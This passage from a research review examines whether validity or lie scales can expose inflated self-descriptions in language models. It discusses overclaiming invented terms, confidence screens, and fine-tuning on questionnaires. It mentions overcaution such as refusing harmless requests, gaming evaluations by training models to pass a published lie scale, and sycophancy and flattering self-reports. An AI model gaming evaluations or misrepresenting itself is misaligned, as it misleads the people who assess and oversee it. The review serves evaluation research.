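The technique also seems to detect only agentic exaggeration, not communal exaggeration. The bias index was not significantly related to the impression management half of the BIDR. When Paulhus and colleagues compared students' self-ratings with classmates' ratings of them, overclaimers had inflated their extraversion and openness but not their agreeableness.

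### Language models and invented terms

Speed gave the Over-Claiming Questionnaire to GPT-3.5, hoping it would measure the model's tendency to provide false information. The model got a perfect score twice, so she dropped the test.

A perfect score means H is 1 and F is 0, so both z values are infinite and the tester can't calculate the bias. The real items may have been too easy. Paulhus and colleagues took them from a published list of things educated people are supposed to know, and the model's training text probably covered nearly all of them. The training text may also have included the questionnaire itself, though Speed thought many of her tests were hard to find. In either case, the result shows that GPT-3.5 could tell the real items from the made-up ones when asked about them, but not that it would avoid making things up in other situations.

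Newer tests use far more invented terms and ask about them in more ways. For *HypoTermQA* (2024), researchers had a language model invent the terms. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to produce more than 60,000 terms and titles, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of text. They asked 21 models whether terms existed, and also asked questions that assumed they did, such as what a term means.

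The wording made a large difference for many models. The table shows how often some of them answered as if an invented term were real:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

The Over-Claiming Questionnaire is closer to the first kind of question, which may be another reason GPT-3.5 did so well on it. But the gap did not always appear. With invented names of events, works and places, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about 29 per cent of the time with either wording.

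A model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" may be accepting the user's premise, which is closer to acquiescence than to boasting. A tester could separate the two by having the model rate its familiarity with the term before asking for an explanation. A high rating would be overclaiming in the original sense. A low rating followed by a confident explanation would suggest that the question's wording prompted the false answer.

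These percentages also measure only false alarms, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0 per cent while being useless. Jung and Gonen therefore asked some of the models about common real concepts too. The models that declined the most questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. These models' low error rates may partly reflect a general readiness to decline, which is why the overclaiming indices use both kinds of item.

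The newest commercial models in this test were two versions of Gemini 2.5, from 2025, so the rates may not hold for later models. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chat products often avoid the mistake by searching the web first.

### Keeping an answer and betting on it

A tester can also ask ordinary questions with known answers and check whether a model's confidence in its answers is justified. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) applied the idea of validity scales to confidence in this way. Cacioli has since withdrawn the main results, but the design and the correction are still useful for judging the method.

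Cacioli gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a set of 524 questions on six kinds of task. After answering, a model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli calculated six indices from these choices and named them after MMPI-3 scales, though none of the questions concerned virtues or symptoms:

| Index | Definition | Invalid if |
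|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model kept | .95 or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers that the model bet on | no fixed limit |
| F | Share of answers withdrawn on questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs | .50 or more |
| Fp | Share of correct answers that the model withdrew | .50 or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn | above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of the more common choice, keep or withdraw | no fixed limit |

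Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. It keeps 72 of the correct answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. L is 15/20, or .75, and Fp is 8/80, or .10. The model withdraws a quarter of its wrong answers, so RBS is .10 − .25 = −.15. No index reaches its limit, so the model passes. The correlation (r) between keeping an answer and the answer being correct is about .18.

In April, four models failed and 16 passed. The average r was .18 among the models that passed and −.20 among those that failed, a difference of 2.17 standard deviations. Cacioli presented this difference as the main evidence that the indices worked.

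### Why the group difference proved little

The comparison was largely circular, because RBS and r contain the same information about direction. Let a and b be the numbers of correct and wrong answers kept, and c and d the numbers of correct and wrong answers withdrawn. Then:

RBS = (bc − ad) / ((a + c)(b + d))

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

RBS and r have positive denominators, and their numerators are opposites, so RBS is above 0 exactly when r is below 0. Three of the four failing models failed at least partly because their RBS was above 0. Their correlations therefore had to be negative, so the group's low average is unsurprising. The fourth, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, failed because it kept 97 per cent of its wrong answers, which also meant it couldn't withdraw wrong answers much more often than correct ones.

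Other apparent support had the same weakness. Cacioli reported that two underlying dimensions explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the indices, much like the separation of under-reporting and over-reporting in clinical tests. But RBS equals L + Fp − 1, so L and Fp completely determine it. F and Fp also nearly duplicate each other, because the questions on which most models keep their answers are mostly ones they get right.

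Cacioli also used the same 20 models to develop and test the system. He set the main limits by reasoning about extreme cases, such as a model that keeps everything, but had no separate models to check them on. A companion paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), reported an even larger difference (d = 2.81) in how well confidence could be used to pick out correct answers. This test was not independent either, because the confidence measure came from the same models' choices on the same questions.

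The limits could also miss a model whose decisions to keep or withdraw answers carried no information about which were right. A model that keeps a random 80 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, has on average an L of .80, an Fp of .20 and an RBS of 0, so it crosses no limit. Cacioli tested this policy in a simulation and described it as "correctly passed" because the bias was mild. But a user who relied on this model's decisions would do no better than by choosing answers at random. The MMPI has a separate scale for random answering, but the April system had no equivalent.

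### The corrected results

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), in a version dated November 2026, replaced the April papers. Their most dramatic result had come from a recording error. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, but the software filled in "keep" and "bet" by default, and the scoring counted the refusals as wrong answers. R1 therefore appeared to keep its mistakes and withdraw its correct answers (r = −.80).

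Automatic grading of the free-text questions was also unreliable. About half of the answers it marked wrong were correct but written differently from the key. An answer key helps only if the tester can apply it accurately. Cacioli dropped these questions from the main analysis, leaving 452 questions.

He also changed the rules. A model now passes only if the data show, with reasonable statistical certainty, that it withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones. The random 80 per cent keeper passes only 2 or 3 per cent of the time under this rule. If the data are too limited for a firm verdict, the model is "indeterminate". Fifteen models passed, four were indeterminate and one was invalid. The four that failed in April fared as follows:

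| Model | Reason for failing in April | Verdict in November |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | F, Fp and RBS | Invalid: withdrew 95% of its correct answers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | L and RBS | Indeterminate: kept 23 of 24 wrong answers |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | L | Indeterminate: kept 26 of 27 wrong answers |
| Gemma 3 1B | RBS | Valid |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen model look overconfident, but they made too few mistakes for the screen to confirm it. Even a model that keeps every wrong answer must make at least 35 mistakes before the screen can classify it as invalid on L, and half of the models made fewer. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would have to answer about 700 questions to make that many mistakes, so the test must get longer as models improve.

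Cacioli no longer reports a group difference in r, because the new rule sorts the models by whether r is clearly positive. He acknowledges that the screen is no more sensitive than a direct test of r, but it also shows how a model fails. If the model withdraws nearly everything, a tester can try a different way of asking. If it keeps nearly everything, the tester can collect more errors.

The new verdicts are provisional. When Cacioli repeatedly drew a random half of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90 per cent of the time. He also finalized the new rules using the same data and has not yet tested them on new answers to this kind of question.

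The verdicts also depended on how the models expressed confidence. Cacioli had data from the same 20 models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. R1's ratings were fairly informative, with a correct answer rated higher than a wrong one about 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. For the three Gemma 3 models, which had passed the first test, the figure was 50 to 58 per cent, where 50 is chance. Across all 20 models, results on the two tests were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of −.07).

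A tester who uses stated confidence must also decide what counts as high. Most models rarely gave low numbers, so in a group of 33, 24 were judged invalid with a cutoff of 50, but 28 or 29 passed with a cutoff between 90 and 95. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) set the cutoff at the midpoint when applying an earlier version of the screen to small models, so its verdicts may depend heavily on that choice.

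### From knowledge to character

Questions with verifiable answers can expose false claims to knowledge and misplaced confidence, but they can't yet replace lie-scale items, which are about character. The MMPI's L counts virtues that a person claims, while Cacioli's L counts mistakes that a model stands by. A model could withdraw every wrong answer in chemistry and still falsely claim to be patient with rude users, or it could stand by all its wrong answers and describe its own conduct modestly.

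Models that exaggerate their knowledge might still tend to exaggerate their traits too, in which case a test of knowledge could serve as a warning about the trait profile. Neither Jung and Gonen nor Cacioli compared their results with trait scores, so there is no evidence of this in models. The evidence from people is discouraging, since overclaimers did not inflate their agreeableness, one of the traits on which models describe themselves most favourably. Cacioli also found that a verdict on a model's confidence didn't carry over from one way of asking to another, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to claims about kindness or honesty.

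Some self-descriptions can be checked against something like an answer key, such as the earlier example of a model's claim that its first impressions are always right. A claim to be patient is harder to check because the tester must first decide which replies count as patient, then observe the model with enough difficult users to see how often it gives such replies.

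## Could a validity scale expose a trait profile produced by optimization?

A lie scale can't show on its own that a model's claim to be patient is an artifact of optimization, because a model that has become more patient and one that has only learned to describe itself as patient may give the same answers to both the trait items and the lie items. Observing the model with enough difficult users to judge its patience is more direct, but it is slower and more expensive than collecting a few dozen answers.

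### What the lie score would show in each case

The four sources of a favourable trait score described earlier would affect a lie score differently:

| Source of the good trait score | Likely effect on the lie score | Is the trait score an artifact? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed disposition | Rises if the lie items describe the same virtue | No |
| General lean toward flattering answers | Rises | Yes |
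| Training on the trait items | May not change | Yes, unless behaviour changes too |
| Recognizing the test | Rises if the model answers everything more favourably, but may not if it recognizes the lie items | Yes, if training produced the reaction |

Training can raise a model's lie score by giving it a general lean toward desirable answers, which is an artifact, or by changing its actual disposition. A tester who treats every high lie score as an artifact would misread the second case. If training has made a model reliably courteous to rude users, for example, it can truthfully agree with the Marlowe–Crowne item about always being courteous, and this raises its lie score.

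### Two models with identical scores

Let t be a model's disposition and b the distortion in its answers, both measured from the average of some comparison group. Leaving out random error, the trait score is:

T = t + b

Suppose the lie score reflects disposition and distortion equally:

V = 0.5t + 0.5b

Here are two models that a tester would like to tell apart:

| | Disposition (t) | Distortion (b) | Trait score (T) | Lie score (V) |
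|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A behaves better than average | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B only describes itself that way | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With these weights, V is always half of T, so the tester learns nothing from the lie score beyond what the trait score already shows. No cut-off can separate the two models. More lie items of the same kind would only measure the same mixture more precisely. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, which means that different values of the unknown quantities produce the same data.

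Equal weights are the worst case. More generally, V = αt + βb, and when α and β differ the tester can solve for the distortion:

b = (V − αT) / (β − α)

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.8, Model A has a lie score of 0.4 and Model B has one of 1.6, and the formula correctly gives distortions of 0 and 2. But the tester has to know the weights. If both weights were actually 0.5, each model would have a lie score of 1, and a tester who assumed 0.2 and 0.8 would calculate a distortion of (1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1 for each. They would wrongly conclude that both profiles were half real and half distorted.

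To estimate the weights, a tester needs some models whose disposition and distortion are already known. Human data can't easily replace such models, because the results of Sühr and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire may not work the same way in models as in people.

A direct measure of behaviour would solve the problem, but it would also make the lie scale unnecessary. If a behavioural score B depends only on t and is measured in the same units as T, then b = T − B, which is 0 for Model A and 2 for Model B.

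### When training leaves the lie score alone

Training a model only on the trait items could raise its trait score without changing its lie score. Call this gain n, so that T = t + b + n, while V stays the same. A third model, C, has an average disposition, no general distortion and an n of 2. Its trait score is 2, like those of A and B, but its lie score is 0. A tester who distrusted every model with a lie score of 1 or more would reject Model A, which does behave better, and accept Model C, whose trait score comes entirely from training on the trait items.

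A published lie scale can also become a training target. A developer could train a model to admit to occasional gossip and bad moods while still giving flattering answers to the trait items. The developer can set the answer to every item, whereas a coached job applicant has to guess how many faults to admit.

Optimization can produce a trait profile that passes a lie scale even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model and releases the most agreeable one whose lie score looks normal. That rule favours versions whose distortions the lie items miss. Training a model to acknowledge its mistakes could also lower its lie score without making the mistakes rarer.

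### Does training on test answers change behaviour?

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's answers to one part of a questionnaire while leaving its other answers mostly unchanged. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models only on answers to a survey of values. They wrote 594 statements about ten values, including achievement, security and conformity, and recorded how each model rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate version of the model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings of all the others. They also trained a control version in the same way, but with no ratings changed.

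The training also changed the models' answers to survey questions they hadn't seen. Nie and colleagues then looked for effects outside the survey, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that puts less weight on security should be less likely to side with the writer.

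The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities moved toward the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, with movement toward a neutral verdict counting half. Compared with the control version, these were some of the gains:

| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
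| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Average of seven values | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Conformity comes closest to a deliberately produced artifact, because the models rated it lower on the survey while their verdicts moved slightly in the opposite direction. The other values show that training on test answers alone can have wider effects, so a tester can't assume that such training changed only the model's test answers.

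It is less clear how widely these effects apply. A model's verdict on a stranger's quarrel is still a stated opinion, and it doesn't show how the model treats its own users. GPT-4o also assigned the expected verdicts, although two people who checked a sample of about 10 per cent generally found them reasonable. In a second test, the model made a series of choices in text-based games. The effect was clearest for achievement, which relates directly to the games' rewards, while results for power were mixed.

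Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on questionnaires to induce narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They first studied how these traits relate to behaviour in 318 people, using tasks such as moral dilemmas and a game that rewards lying. They report that training on as few as 36 questionnaire items shifted the models' results on behavioural measures toward the pattern seen in antisocial people, and that the effects extended beyond the training items.

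If the same happened in the favourable direction, teaching a model to claim kindness would make it somewhat kinder, and part of its higher score would be real. This might not happen, because an ordinary assistant has already been trained extensively to be polite and helpful, and it may have much more room to get worse than to get better.

A large change in questionnaire scores is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training with prompting in four small models, using two opposite preferences from the Myers–Briggs personality test, "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and "Feeling" (personal values and concern for others). They trained the models on preferred and rejected responses that reflected Thinking or Feeling, rather than on questionnaire answers.

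Prompts changed the questionnaire answers more than training did. In the three models with results for both methods, a Thinking prompt cut the share of Feeling answers to between 2 and 9 per cent, while training cut it only to between 30 and 41 per cent. But in a task about choosing machines, training had the larger effect on Llama 3.2 3B. The untrained model chose the machine with the shorter track record 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent with a Thinking prompt and 84 per cent after Thinking training.

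Feeling training reduced the figure to 31 per cent. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained model a Thinking prompt, the figure rose to 66 per cent, still below the 79 per cent of the untrained model with the same prompt. Some of the effect of training therefore persisted despite an instruction to do the opposite, though most of it didn't. It's also hard to say why a Feeling preference should make a model avoid untested machines. Training changed the model's choices, but these may not be the choices that a Feeling score is supposed to predict.

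### How well do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

All of this makes behaviour the deciding evidence, and the most detailed early comparison is *The Personality Illusion*. Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire, a questionnaire about self-regulation and four kinds of behavioural task:

- Risk-taking: The model decided how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card cost points and ended the game.
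- Social bias: The model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for instance Black or White.
- Honesty: The model answered factual questions, some involving invented names, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then rated its confidence in the same answers again. The researchers compared the first rating with the model's accuracy and with the second rating, which gave separate scores for overconfidence and inconsistency.
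- Sycophancy: As described earlier, the model faced a user who disagreed with its answer to a moral dilemma.

Each model completed the full procedure 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three randomness settings.

The earlier finding that only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were significant is weaker evidence against the trait scores than it seems. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed .20 even in people. With 27 runs, a researcher would detect a correlation of .20 only about one time in six. But if models resembled people, nearly all the significant links would have been in the same direction as in people. Only about half were, which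 is stronger evidence against interpreting these scores as we would a person's.

For example, agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. The larger models showed this pattern, while the smaller ones showed the reverse, and both results were significant.

Model size may matter more generally. The direction of the links matched human research 43 to 50 per cent of the time in the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in the largest Qwen model. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, and one such result among 12 models could easily be luck. All of these models are also now old.

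Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently, so a prompt can change a model's self-description without changing this behaviour. But it isn't obvious that a more agreeable model should be more sycophantic, because a kind assistant can disagree with a user about a moral dilemma, and developers would prefer one that does.

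Correlations across runs of the same model also tend to be weak, because the scores vary so little. Post-training reduced the variation in Big Five scores by about 40 per cent, so self-descriptions were similar from one run to the next.

### More specific questions and more models

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, asked whether the Big Five was simply too broad. They gave 11 models questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their attitudes and intentions about that specific act. Instead of asking whether the model was cautious in general, for example, they asked about turning over cards carefully in the game. They then gave the task either in the same conversation or in a new one. These are the average correlations between self-reports and behaviour:

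| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about the model's behaviour, whether or not it could see its earlier answers. The specific questions did better, but they stopped predicting sycophancy when those answers were hidden. The model had apparently been acting in line with what it had already said in the conversation. Someone who gives a questionnaire and a behavioural test in one conversation could therefore mistake this effect for a lasting disposition.

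The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Assigning personas made self-descriptions more stable in most cases but did not restore their correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

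Testers choosing between models need to know whether the one that describes itself more favourably also behaves better. Contreras (2026) made this comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

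The average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was .09 (95 per cent confidence interval −.07 to .18). Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40. The correlation for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, was −.14, even though people rated this quality most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters put it slightly above average.

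With only 25 models, the results for single scales are imprecise. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −.18 to .70. The low average is harder to dismiss, because the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. Contreras also wrote the items for language models, so the low average can't be the result of using items about human life.

A weak correlation does not by itself mean that models flatter themselves. If three models have true patience scores of 1, 2 and 3 and report 2, 3 and 1, the correlation is −.50, although the average is exactly right. An optimization artifact changes the level of a score, and none of these three studies measured whether training had raised self-descriptions more than it improved behaviour. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.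 This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same models before and after that training.

### The best case for a lie scale

The identification problem would be much smaller if the lie score depended mainly on distortion. A tester could work toward this by writing new items, which are necessary anyway because so many of the old ones don't apply to language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, dropped 17 of the 33 Marlowe–Crowne statements as inapplicable.

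The most useful new items would claim virtues that no current model has, such as "I have never misunderstood a user's question" (an invented example). Every widely used model has misunderstood somebody, so even a well-behaved model can't truthfully agree, and α should be close to zero. But developers often train assistants to say that they make mistakes, so a model might reject this item because of that training and still exaggerate its patience. Items about narrower failings, such as giving in to a user who is wrong, may be less affected by such stock answers.

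The tester should also keep the items unpublished and replace them regularly. Even this gives limited protection with a commercial model, because the developer's servers receive the items every time someone runs the test.

Comparing versions of the same model before and after training would help too. Some developers release a model at several stages of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses four stages of the Tulu 3 series, from the Llama 3.1 70B base model to the version after reinforcement learning. As in the earlier comparisons, any part of the lie score that is the same in both versions cancels out.

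The comparison still doesn't separate disposition from distortion. With equal weights, a rise of 2 in the trait score comes with a rise of 1 in the lie score, whether disposition or distortion caused it. But if agreeableness jumps at one stage while the lie score doesn't change, narrow training on the trait items becomes a more likely explanation than a general lean toward desirable answers, and the tester can search that stage's training data for those items. Comparing two post-trained stages is safer than comparing either with the base model, which needs a different prompt format.

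A lie scale could also help decide which models to examine first. Suppose disposition and distortion vary independently and by the same amount across models, and the lie scale has a reliability of .70. Among models with the same trait score, the lie score would then correlate with distortion as follows:

| Weight of disposition (α) | Weight of distortion (β) | Correlation with distortion |
|---|---|---|
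| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | .29 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | .49 |
| 0 | 1 | .73 |

If a tester had a hundred candidate models and could run behavioural tests on only twenty, a correlation of .49 would help in choosing the twenty, but it would be too weak to justify a verdict on any single model. The twenty should include a few models with low lie scores, because training on the test items could have lowered those scores.

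### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test the idea by producing both real improvements and artifacts themselves. They would start from several open models and train many versions of each in one of these ways:

| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Conversations in which the assistant is patient and considerate, with no self-descriptions |
| Test answers | Favourable answers to the trait questionnaire only |
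| General flattery | Favourable answers to many kinds of questions about itself |
| Coached | Favourable trait answers, plus ordinary answers to a published lie scale |
| Control | The same questionnaire items with the model's original answers |

The researchers shouldn't assume that every version in the test-answers group is an artifact, because Nie and colleagues found that this kind of training can affect more than survey answers. They need to measure each version's behavior, for instance in 200 conversations with scripted users who are rude, confused or mistaken. These conversations should be separate from the questionnaires, because Kocielnik and colleagues' results depended heavily on what the model could see.

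People who don't know which version they are reading should rate the replies. AI judges would be cheaper, but they may share a bias with the models' self-descriptions. Contreras found that on responsiveness, a broad scale of how good an assistant the model is, self-descriptions correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings and only .18 with people's. If there is a shared bias, a study that relied on AI judges could make an artifact look like a real improvement.

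The behaviour group would show how much the trait score should rise for a given improvement in conduct. The researchers would decide in advance how large an excess over that amount counts as an artifact. If the behaviour group's trait scores don't rise, the questionnaire isn't measuring this conduct, and adding a lie scale can't fix that.

A second team would receive only code numbers, trait scores and lie scores. It would choose a cut-off using versions of half the original models, then classify versions of the other half before anyone revealed the behavioural results. The study should report these figures:

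1. Sensitivity to artifacts, with a separate figure for the coached group.
2. Specificity among the real improvements.
3. Accuracy on matched pairs. Each pair would contain an artifact and a real improvement with the same trait score, like Models B and A, and the team would have to pick the artifact. Guessing would be right half the time.

The matched pairs test the identification argument most directly. If the team does no better than guessing, the lie score adds nothing to the trait score, however well it separates the trained versions from the controls.

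The study would need many versions. If it included 40 artifacts and the team caught 32, the sensitivity would be .80, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .65 to .90. Running the same version a thousand times wouldn't narrow this interval much. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to treat a language model as an individual or a population, but here the versions differ in their training, so each separately trained version counts as one case. Versions of the same original model may also resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

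Testers should also compare the lie scale with a short behavioural test that takes about as much effort to run. If ten conversations with rude users identify the artifacts just as well, testers have little reason to use lie-scale items such as "Have you ever lost your temper?"
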